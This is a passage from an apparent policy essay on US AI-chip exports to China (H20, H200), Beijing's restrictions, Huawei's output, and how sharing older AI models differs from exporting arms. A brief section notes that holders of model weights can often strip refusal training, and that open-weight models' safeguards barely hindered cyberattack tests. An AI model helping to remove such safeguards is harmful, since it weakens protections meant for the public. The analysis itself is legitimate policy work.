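| H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | No |
| H800 | 15,824 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 | Until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | Designed for the 2023 rule |
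| H200 | 15,824 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | Case by case from January 2026 |

### What an H20 could do

DeepSeek took about 54 days to complete the main stage of V3's training on 2,048 H800s. If arithmetic speed was the limiting factor, the same number of H20s would have needed about a year. To finish in 54 days, DeepSeek would have needed roughly 13,700 H20s, with a much larger network and several times as much electricity. A rich company could still do this. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that Tencent installed H20s in a facility that it used to train a large model, and argues that the installation very likely broke a separate American restriction on supercomputers.

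The H20 can run a model for one user about a fifth faster than the H100, although it has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, because fetching the model's weights from memory takes much longer than the arithmetic. For a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, the chip has to fetch 70 gigabytes and perform about 140 billion operations to write one token. The H20 fetches the weights in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in 20.9, and either chip does the arithmetic in less than half a millisecond.

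This explains why published comparisons of the two chips seem contradictory. SemiAnalysis reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China ran language models over 20 percent faster than the H100. Tom's Hardware put the H20 at 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI workloads. The 6.69 figure is the ratio of the chips' arithmetic speeds, which matters when arithmetic is the bottleneck.

The H20's advantage shrinks when it serves many people at once, because a chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. In the same example, arithmetic becomes the H20's bottleneck at about 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 45. The H20 is also slower at reading long questions. However, the chip must keep a separate record of each user's conversation and fetch it for every new token, so long conversations make memory the bottleneck again. After loading the model, the H20 has 26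 gigabytes left for these records, compared with 10 on the H100.

The 2023 cut mainly restrained buyers who wanted to train large models. Chinese companies also needed chips to run their models for the public, and the H20 was hardly a downgrade for that work. Rhodium Group called it ideal for running models and argued in 2025 that allowing its sale would relieve a bottleneck in spreading AI through China's economy.

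Training then began to depend more on writing text quickly, which the H20 did well. Developers increasingly improved models through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever produced the good ones. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of writing those attempts a critical bottleneck. An H20 could write them while chips with faster arithmetic updated the weights. In 2023, when the American government chose which property to restrict, most of the computing in training went into reading text rather than writing it. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20 as well, and by that December McGuire listed memory bandwidth alongside total processing performance as a property that American controls limited.

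A downgrade restrains a buyer only if it weakens what the buyer most needs and the buyer cannot compensate in another way. Russia's refusal to transfer fighter engine technology held China back for many years because China could not make up for weaker engines by using more of them. DeepSeek, however, could make up for slow links between chips with better software, and a company with slow chips can buy more of them.

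### The H200, an older chip sold whole

In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a full-strength chip one generation behind its best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It allows case-by-case approval for chips with a total processing performance score below 21,000 and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The chips must already have been on sale in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must check a sample of each batch.

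The H200 uses the same processor as the H100, with six stacks of newer memory instead of five. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* calls it "essentially a memory-heavy version" of the H100. It does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20, and has 20 percent more memory bandwidth and equally fast links to other chips. Chinese developers could train or run models on it without workarounds.

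How far the H200 lagged behind Nvidia's best chip depends on the task. McGuire put the best American chips at about five times the performance of Huawei's best, the Ascend 910C, which scores 12,032 according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. By these figures, Nvidia's flagship at the time, the B300, was nearly four times as powerful as the H200. But the B300's high score comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mostly for running models. On 16-bit numbers, it is only a little over twice as fast as the H200, and it has about 1.7 times the memory bandwidth.

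Nvidia had also proposed the B30A, a cut-down chip from its newest generation with about half the performance of a B300, but Trump declined to allow it. The Institute for Progress estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster with the same total performance. Halving a chip's performance does little to limit buyers if they can buy twice as many for roughly the same total price.

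The B30A's total processing performance would have been too high for it to qualify under the January rule, but the older H200 has 20 percent more memory bandwidth. A full-strength older chip can therefore be better than a cut-down newer one for work that depends on memory bandwidth.

The January rule sets a fixed ceiling, so the H200 will fall further behind newer chips. *Nvidia's chips are back in China* (Carroll, 2026) reported that same month that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, was already in production and had 22 times the "performance value" of the chips allowed to China. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia says Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the B300's generation. Where electricity is scarce, a buyer cannot easily make up for the H200's lower efficiency by using more of them.

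China has plenty of electricity, so the number of chips may matter more than their age. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The rule caps shipments of a chip to China at half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. As American buyers move on to newer chips, they will order few more H200s, so China's allowance will almost stop growing.

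## Did China settle for the cut-down chips?

Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of H20s while Washington and Beijing both allowed it, and they have since asked for far more American chips than they received. From the summer of 2025, the main obstacle was often Beijing, which discouraged them from buying the H20 and then kept out most of the better H200s that Washington had approved. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, kept developing its own.

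### The H20 goes off sale and comes back

Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the H20 in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Demand rose again early in 2025, when DeepSeek's models became popular and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy H20s to run them.

On 9 April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia in a letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge for the lost business. Rhodium Group points out that the letter went out the same day the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent, shortly after China had restricted exports of seven rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

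The Trump administration reversed its ban on the H20 in July and promised Nvidia export licences. Lutnick suggested that this was a concession in return for rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate a few weeks earlier that there would be no such trade. Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, meant to hold back Chinese industry, from "transactional" ones that Washington can bargain away. Trading away the H20 ban may have helped the negotiations, but it also showed Chinese buyers that their supply depended on a trade dispute. In August, Trump defended the sales by calling the chip "obsolete". The Washington Examiner reported that the US government would receive 15 percent of the revenue.

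Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy H20s, citing security concerns. The concerns may have been partly a pretext, but Congress was considering a bill that would make chipmakers verify where their chips were, through tracking features or inspection. A Chinese energy-efficiency rule from 2024 also technically barred data centres from installing the H20. According to Brookings, Nvidia sold none of the chips that Washington had agreed to license again, and it stopped making them.

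### The H200 arrives slowly

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25 percent going to the US government. The government collects its share as a tariff when the chips, made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, enter the United States on their way to China. In principle, the payment gives the government a financial interest in continued sales, much as a royalty does in Choi's account of licensing.

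Congress was hostile to the sales from the start. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that the committee voted 42 to 2 on 21 January for a bill to require licences for such exports. Chinese officials could see that a different president or a new law might end the sales.

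By mid-May, Chinese companies had not bought any H200s. After meeting Xi Jinping that month, Trump said this was "because they chose not to" and that China wanted to develop its own chips. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of the chip to China.

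Beijing eased its restrictions a little that summer. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, and regulators let companies use more of them in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border (Goel, 2026, *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*). That permission was a limited concession because Hong Kong has little spare electricity or data-centre space. Every purchase for the mainland still needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency.

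Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of about $25,000 per chip, that would be roughly 96,000 chips. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

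The halt may have had more to do with American politics than with Chinese demand. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, in a scandal that drew attention to the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department issued a rule against leasing advanced chips in other countries to Chinese companies.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after Trump intervened, and he testified to Congress in early December. He told House investigators that he did not deny reports of smuggling, according to *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026). On 3 December, senators questioned him about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). As of 5 December, no public report indicated that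 H200 shipments had resumed.

### What companies wanted and what Beijing allowed

Reuters reported around the end of 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s. On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made public American licence records that show even greater demand. The records also include chips from Nvidia's American competitor AMD.

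| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Requested in American licence applications | 3.4 million from Nvidia and AMD |
| Approved by Washington, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 from Nvidia and AMD |
| In Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s |
| Obtained by several large Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 H200s each |

The applications probably overstate what companies would have bought. A company that expects officials to cut its request has a reason to ask for too much, and Mast suspects that two firms named in Nvidia's applications are fronts for smugglers. But the gap between demand and delivery is too large for inflated applications to explain. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Washington approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries. That is about 15 times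 as many as Tencent reportedly received.

Washington also limited supply by refusing or not deciding on about three-quarters of what companies had requested, but Beijing's limit was much tighter.

Chinese companies had good reasons to want Nvidia's chips. They increasingly ran finished models on Chinese chips, but most still used Nvidia's for training. Many did not want to depend on Huawei, which competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing, and some are designing their own chips for this reason.

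Chinese companies could also train models on American chips without importing them, because data centres in Singapore and Malaysia bought Nvidia chips and leased them out. Brookings considers the reported scale small, but because of this leasing, Beijing's refusal seems to have deprived Chinese companies of less computing power than the import figures suggest. Regulators could protect Chinese chipmakers at home while the country's AI companies rented what they needed abroad. The November rule was meant to end that arrangement.

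### Why Beijing said no

Brookings compares the policy to China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard. In the early 2000s China kept them out of domestic payments, even though they had better networks than UnionPay, a new Chinese company. Shops and customers put up with a worse service while UnionPay improved. China agreed to open the market after losing a World Trade Organization case in 2012, but Mastercard processed its first domestic payment there only in 2024, and by June 2026 Visa still had no licence. By then UnionPay was as good as its foreign competitors.

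If Chinese officials see AI chips in the same way, they might accept somewhat weaker AI models for several years in return for a strong chip industry later. This bet is riskier than the one on payment cards because a chip shortage could leave China's AI companies behind at a critical time, whereas a slow card network did not stop China from developing a better one.

The risk of being cut off again was another reason. The US government had in effect approved the H20's design by publishing limits that Nvidia then met, but it still stopped the chip's sale. A company that rebuilt its software and data centres around the H200 could expect the same treatment. Nvidia's halt in November supports this reasoning, because Chinese companies had been receiving H200s in useful numbers for only about four months and China had done nothing obvious to cause the halt.

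Brookings also argues, less convincingly, that China can manage without American chips. DeepSeek tuned its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei expects a circuit-stacking method it is developing to make its chips competitive with TSMC's most advanced ones by 2031. But Beijing let in some H200s in August so that its leading companies could keep training advanced models, which it would hardly have done if China had enough good chips of its own.

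Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, wrote that large H200 purchases could "slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and give Chinese companies less reason to adapt their software to domestic chips. Lutnick hoped for much the same result. American officials and Chinese regulators both seem to have thought that easy access to Nvidia's chips would weaken Chinese chipmaking, and the regulators limited access partly for that reason. So even when an export satisfies a country's companies, it may not satisfy their government, which can forbid them to buy it.

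McGuire, a former US official, explained the refusal of the H20 differently. He argued that Chinese companies were so short of computing power that any American chip would have helped them, so the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get a better one. The H200 offer a few months later fits this well, and Pakistan had won its F-16s in the same way. But China then refused most of the H200s too. It could have been holding out for Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, as Pakistan had held out for a better radar. However, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip controls were not a major topic when Trump met Xi in May 2026, which would be odd if Beijing had been refusing H200s mainly to get something better.

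The rationing in August looks more like a compromise between two Chinese goals. Ten thousand chips helped a company train models but fell far short of its needs, so it still had to buy Chinese chips for much of its other work.

### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales make two main arguments. One is that the sales could deprive Huawei of money it needs to develop its next chip, since each H200 that Alibaba buys might replace an Ascend it would otherwise have bought from Huawei. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that keeping Nvidia out would give Huawei a huge home market from which it could expand abroad. Huang said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

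The other argument is that a chip ban forces Chinese developers to improve Huawei's software. Developers write programs for Nvidia chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia has improved for nearly two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer and harder to use. As long as most Chinese developers work with CUDA, few of them find and fix the faults in CANN, and companies have less reason to switch. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that denying China American chips would push it to develop its own more effectively.

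Some historical evidence suggests that China did. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* reports that Nvidia dominated China's AI chip market about five years ago and that Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology. Those companies could have bought Chinese chips then but mostly didn't.

The argument that chip imports deprive Huawei of revenue is weaker in the short term because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. If Huawei can sell every Ascend it makes, importing an H200 adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Imports would hurt Huawei only once its production caught up with demand, or if investors and officials expected that to happen and cut its funding in advance.

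A developer with enough Nvidia chips has little reason to learn CANN even if Ascends are scarce, so the software argument doesn't depend on a surplus of Chinese chips. But Huawei is trying to make the switch easier. Rhodium Group describes the company's work on software that would let CUDA programs run on Ascend chips. Huawei took the same approach with its phones, whose operating system first ran Android apps and later dropped Android completely. If the new software works, years of dependence on CUDA might hold back Chinese chips less than American officials hope.

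### How much can Huawei make?

Opponents say the sales give China computing power it cannot make for itself. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* asks why a country winning a race would give its main adversary the means to catch up. The strength of this objection depends largely on Huawei's chip output.

In December 2025, McGuire estimated that output from the companies' published plans and from reports about Huawei's factories. To be cautious, McGuire also ran the numbers with Huawei making twice as many chips as the highest public estimates for 2025, and growing fast after that:

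| Year | Huawei chips (generous assumption) | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | About 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | About 2% |

Huawei's share falls even though its production grows faster, because each new Nvidia chip is much more powerful than the last. If Huawei's production is closer to public estimates, its share is under 3 percent and falls to 1 percent by 2027.

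Huawei's manufacturing problem comes from separate export controls, which keep its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. McGuire judges that SMIC is stuck with a process that TSMC used for Nvidia's 2020 A100. By Huawei's own plan, its 2026 chips would have lower total processing performance than the existing Ascend 910C. Many of the earlier Ascends may not have been Chinese-made, since TSMC produced nearly three million of the processors inside them before the United States discovered that Huawei had ordered them through other companies.

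A newer estimate supports the same conclusion. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, which would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because McGuire compared all of Huawei's AI chips with Nvidia's alone, while the newer estimate compares only Huawei's latest chips with the output of several American companies.

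McGuire favours strict controls, and the estimates rest on guesses about factories that Huawei keeps secret. The estimates also leave out other chipmakers, but including those would probably widen the American lead. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, would add about 12 percent to Huawei's total if it met its plans, and Google's chips would add about 34 percent to Nvidia's. Even if Huawei made several times as many chips as McGuire assumed, it would still be far behind.

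Despite the chip shortage, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model in July 2026, K3, that almost matched the most advanced American models. A Chinese company can compete with far fewer chips than Nvidia sells, because it needs only enough to train and run a competitive model, while Nvidia supplies customers all over the world for many purposes. The shortage still makes each imported chip more valuable to China, because there is no domestic chip to replace it.

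This undermines a common defence of the sales, that controls achieve nothing because Chinese chips are already as good as American ones. If they were, China would have little use for the H200, and offering it would do little to hold Huawei back. If Chinese chips are scarce and much worse, as the production figures suggest, the H200 could draw buyers away from them, but the same advantage means that selling it would add greatly to China's computing power.

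So few chips have been sold so far that this dispute is mostly about the future. In warning about the H200, McGuire assumed that three million would be exported in 2026, enough for four Chinese companies to each build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating. In the only quarter with substantial sales, probably about 3 percent of that number were sold.

### Fixed ceiling or sliding scale

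Rhodium Group describes the Biden administration's controls as "freeze-in-place", a fixed ceiling meant to maximize the American lead. The policy gave little weight to foreign availability, the traditional export-control principle that a ban achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent product elsewhere.

If the limit on exported chips stays fixed, the buyer may eventually make chips that are just as good. McGuire expects Huawei's first chip better than the H200, the Ascend 960, to arrive at the end of 2027 and be widely available in 2028. If the limit hasn't risen by then and Huawei can make enough of these chips, Chinese companies will be able to buy from Huawei anything Nvidia is allowed to sell them, or better. The Trump administration used this argument for allowing the H20.

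A sliding scale tied to Huawei's progress would always let Chinese companies import a chip slightly better than the best domestic one. The House Select Committee proposed a strict version in August 2025, which would have allowed chips at most marginally better than China's own. The H200 went well beyond that limit. Its total processing performance is about a third higher than that of Huawei's Ascend 910C, and the gap is larger in practice, since DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as the H100, a chip similar to the H200.

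Rhodium Group points out a problem with a sliding scale, under which Washington would allow better exports whenever Huawei makes a better chip. Beijing would gain twice from funding Huawei, because it would get the Chinese chip and then a better American one. This would give China a reason to keep Huawei's chip programme alive even if nobody wanted to buy its Ascend chips. Egypt and Syria had no such programmes to bargain with when they pressed Moscow for better weapons, so they needed other leverage.

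A fixed ceiling doesn't reward progress in this way, but the buyer can get a better chip only by making one. So neither rule would remove China's reason to build its own chips. The rules differ more in their effect on Chinese companies. Under a fixed ceiling, companies will switch to Huawei's chips willingly once those chips pass the permitted level. They will always prefer the import under a sliding scale, so Beijing has to force them to buy Chinese chips, and China's AI models are weaker as a result.

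Rhodium expected Washington to loosen controls only on finished chips and to keep withholding the machines that make them, because the plan works only if Huawei stays behind. Russia had similarly sold China finished fighter engines while withholding the means to make them, and China funded its own engine throughout.

In practice the United States followed neither rule consistently. It lowered the permitted level in 2023, lowered it again in April 2025, restored it in July and raised it sharply for the H200. A sliding scale can discourage a buyer from building its own chips only if the buyer expects the permitted level to keep rising, and China had seen it move both ways within a few months.

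### What the case can prove

China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chips. It set up a national fund for semiconductors in 2014 and made chips a priority of its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, the following year. In 2019, the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology. Huawei responded by developing its own, and in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese company SMIC.

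The controls of October 2022 probably made this effort more urgent. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a "whole-of-nation effort" in response to them. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. But the effort was already growing and might have kept growing without the controls, so its growth after 2022 does not show how much they added.

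Later policy changed too often to separate the effects of selling from those of refusing to sell:

| Period | American policy | Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | Allowed the H20 | Let companies buy it |
| April to July 2025 | Stopped the H20 | Backed domestic chips |
| July to December 2025 | Allowed the H20 again | Discouraged purchases |
| January to July 2026 | Licensed the H200 | Kept out almost all of them |
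| August to mid-November 2026 | Licensed the H200 | Let in small batches |
| From 17 November 2026 | Left the licensing rule in place, but Nvidia stopped shipping | Continued to restrict imports |

A new AI chip usually takes two or three years to design and put into production, and a factory often takes longer. Most of these periods lasted only a few months. Huawei's 2026 chips reflect decisions it made before Trump approved the H200, and it published its three-year plan in September 2025. Any effect of the H200 on Chinese chip design may not be visible until 2028.

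Production is also a poor measure of effort, because the restrictions on chipmaking machines limit output. Huawei could spend twice as much and still make few extra chips. Disappointing output in 2027 would therefore not be evidence that Nvidia's sales had reduced Huawei's ambition.

The best test is the period from late 2023 to April 2025, when companies could legally buy large numbers of H20s and Beijing let them. If the H20 had satisfied China, its chip programme should have slowed. Instead, Huawei kept developing its Ascend chips, and the government kept supporting it. The test is imperfect because Washington had just tightened its rules for the second time in a year and the H20 was poor at training. How China would respond to a good chip with a supply it had reason to trust remains untested. Rhodium Group thinks keeping China dependent was arguably viable before October 2022, but that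 the controls themselves ended that possibility.

China appears to have used the chips it imported while continuing to develop its own. There is little sign that the H20 or H200 satisfied Beijing, which turned down most of what Washington offered. There is also little sign that either chip taught Huawei much. Huawei's main difficulty is manufacturing, and owning a finished chip does not give SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, the machines to produce one.

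AI models are a different matter because Chinese companies used American chips to build them, so the exports very likely sped up their work on competing models. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and companies used H20s to serve its models to the public. Beijing acted as if it saw the same difference when it let in tens of thousands of H200s for training and left hundreds of thousands in Hong Kong.

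## How is an older AI model different from an older tank or chip?

American chips helped China mainly by letting its developers train and run their own models. An AI model would help more directly, because it can write code for the next model and its answers can be used as training data. A model is also far easier to copy than a chip, and far easier to take away if the leader keeps the weights. But AI advances so quickly that an American model only six months old would be little better than what Chinese labs already make.

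### Copies are free, but running them takes chips

A seller of tanks or chips controls how many it delivers. The United States capped H200 sales to China, and Beijing let Tencent have about 10,000. Capping the number of copies of a model's weights would be pointless, because a recipient with one copy can make more. It can also give a copy to a third country, which could use the model as soon as it had the chips to run it. By contrast, after Egypt gave North Korea a few Scuds, North Korean engineers took several years to fly their own version.

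A copy of a model's weights costs the leader almost nothing to produce, but sharing it is a single, all-or-nothing decision because the leader can't send a small batch first and wait to see how the rival behaves.

Running the copies takes many chips. According to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary disks. Loading one copy into chip memory, however, takes 20 H200s and leaves hardly any room for users' conversations. Chips still limit how much use a rival gets from a model, so a leader that gave away weights would keep some influence if it also controlled the supply of chips.

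Holding the weights removes most of the rival's risk of being cut off, because a model needs no spare parts and nobody can recall it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists as one benefit of open weights that a provider can't change or retire a model people rely on. But the rival would still depend on the leader for the next generation, and a model loses its value much faster than a tank.

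### A model can work on its successor

An older AI model can help build the next one because it can write software, run experiments and analyse the results, which is much of the work involved. An exported T-72 could help its buyer design a better tank only by being taken apart. In this respect, a model is more like the Soviet specialists who worked in Chinese missile factories than the missiles themselves.

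The best evidence of how much this matters is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. At that rate, a year's progress takes about seven months.

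The estimate is uncertain because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so some of its advantage may lie in how its researchers use the models, which a rival would not get with the weights.

A rival would also gain less from an older model than Anthropic gains from its newest one, and the rival already has its own models to help with research. Suppose a Chinese laboratory works 1.3 times as fast with its own model as with none, and would work 1.4 times as fast with the imported one. Research that takes it 12 months now would take about 11 with the imported model. A laboratory with no useful model of its own would cut the same 12 months to fewer than nine.

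This difference between models and weapons gives the leader the most reason to worry, and it will matter more as models do more of the research. It also makes a harmless downgrade harder to design, because businesses that use models to write software want much the same ability as AI laboratories do.

### A model's answers can train another model

Distillation, which means training one model directly on another's answers, has no close equivalent in the arms trade. Owning Su-27 engines did not teach Chinese engineers how to cast the turbine blades.

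The rival acquires some of the model's abilities this way, but it doesn't learn how the leader trained the model or which approaches failed. It may therefore have trouble going further on its own, as China did when it enlarged the R-2 missile.

A model's age greatly affects how much a rival gains by distilling it. A student model mostly learns to do what its teacher can do, so a rival gains little by distilling a model about as good as its own. If Anthropic's accusations are right, Chinese laboratories already collect Claude's answers without permission. Permission to use a six-month-old model would be a poor substitute unless the leader had also found a way to stop the unauthorized collection.

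### Limits and cut-offs

Nvidia switched off many of the H20's cores, and its customers had no practical way to switch them back on. Limits on what a model will help with are much easier to remove. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo this easily with further training. Other safeguards, such as monitoring users and banning those who misuse the model, work only while the developer controls access. When AISI tested the cyberattack skills of two recent Chinese open-weight models, the models' safeguards hardly interfered.

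A leader that hands over weights can't rely on a cut-down version, because the recipient can remove its refusals, so the leader has to decide how old a model to give. An older model lacks the newer abilities altogether, so removing refusals wouldn't unlock them.

A leader that shares a model through an API keeps its safeguards and can end the service immediately, as happened to foreign users when the United States restricted access to its newest models in 2026. Customers cannot stockpile access to a model, whereas Chinese companies can keep using the H200 chips they have received.

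The leader's ability to cut off API access makes sharing a model safer for the leader but makes relying on it riskier for the rival. In the earlier numerical example, the rival stopped building its own model only if it put the chance of a cut-off below one half. A government might believe the chance is that low in quiet times, but it would be much less confident about a crisis, when it would most need the model. Fear of a cut-off also gives the rival a reason to distil the model while it still has access, since a customer can save only the model's answers.

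A cut-off might do less damage than this suggests, because switching a company's software from one model to another usually takes far less work than moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. That makes the offer less risky for a rival to accept, but it also makes the rival less dependent on the leader.

### How much worse is a six-month-old model?

The Su-27 was about seven years old when China bought it, and it was still one of the best fighters in the world. An AI model of that age would be obsolete. A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time.

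METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the professionals took, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

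The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also won't succeed half the time on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

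In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If growth is steady, a model six months older is 6 ÷ 3.6, or about 1.7, doublings behind. Its horizon would be:

27 ÷ 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 8.5 hours

By the same formula, a rival seven months behind already has a model with a horizon of about 7 hours. The offer would raise that horizon by a fifth, which is one month's progress. A rival 12 months behind has a model with a horizon of only 2.7 hours, so the same offer would more than triple it.

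| How far the rival is behind | Horizon of its own model | Gain from a six-month-old model (8.5 hours) | Gain from a three-month-old model (15.2 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12.5 hours | None | 1 month |
| 7 months | 7.0 hours | 1 month | 4 months |
| 8 months | 5.8 hours | 2 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 2.7 hours | 6 months | 9 months |

The rival's gain in months is its lag minus the age of the model on offer, whatever the doubling time. A single transfer would stay useful for roughly that long. If a rival seven months behind received a model about six months old and kept up its own programme, it would have something better after about a month. The leader would have to keep sending newer models to give the rival any lasting reason to stop that programme.

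METR put the time horizon of AI models at about an hour in March 2025, and it has since doubled every 4.2 months on average, reaching 27 hours. If that growth was steady, a six-month-old model would have a horizon of about 10 hours. The comparison is rough because the 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks.

Progress also comes in jumps. AISI saw some of its largest ever gains in cyber ability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In early December, a six-month-old model would date from after that jump and a nine-month-old model from before it, so the three-month difference in age could matter much more than the formula suggests.

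The number of hours is less reliable than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 8.5 hours could really be 4 or 20. But the rival's 7 hours would be wrong by the same factor, so the offered model's horizon would still be only a fifth longer.

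Increasing a time horizon by the same multiple can also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The distortion mostly affects tasks shorter than half an hour, so it should have little effect on the figures in the table.

A more serious problem is that time horizons may not describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. If Naam is right, both an older model and the models the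 rival already has are closer in practice to the newest model than time horizons suggest.

### How far behind is China?

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes the method, which comes from exam scoring. CAISI treated the models as students and the test tasks as exam questions. It gave each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best accounted for which models solved which tasks.

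DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93 percent of tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

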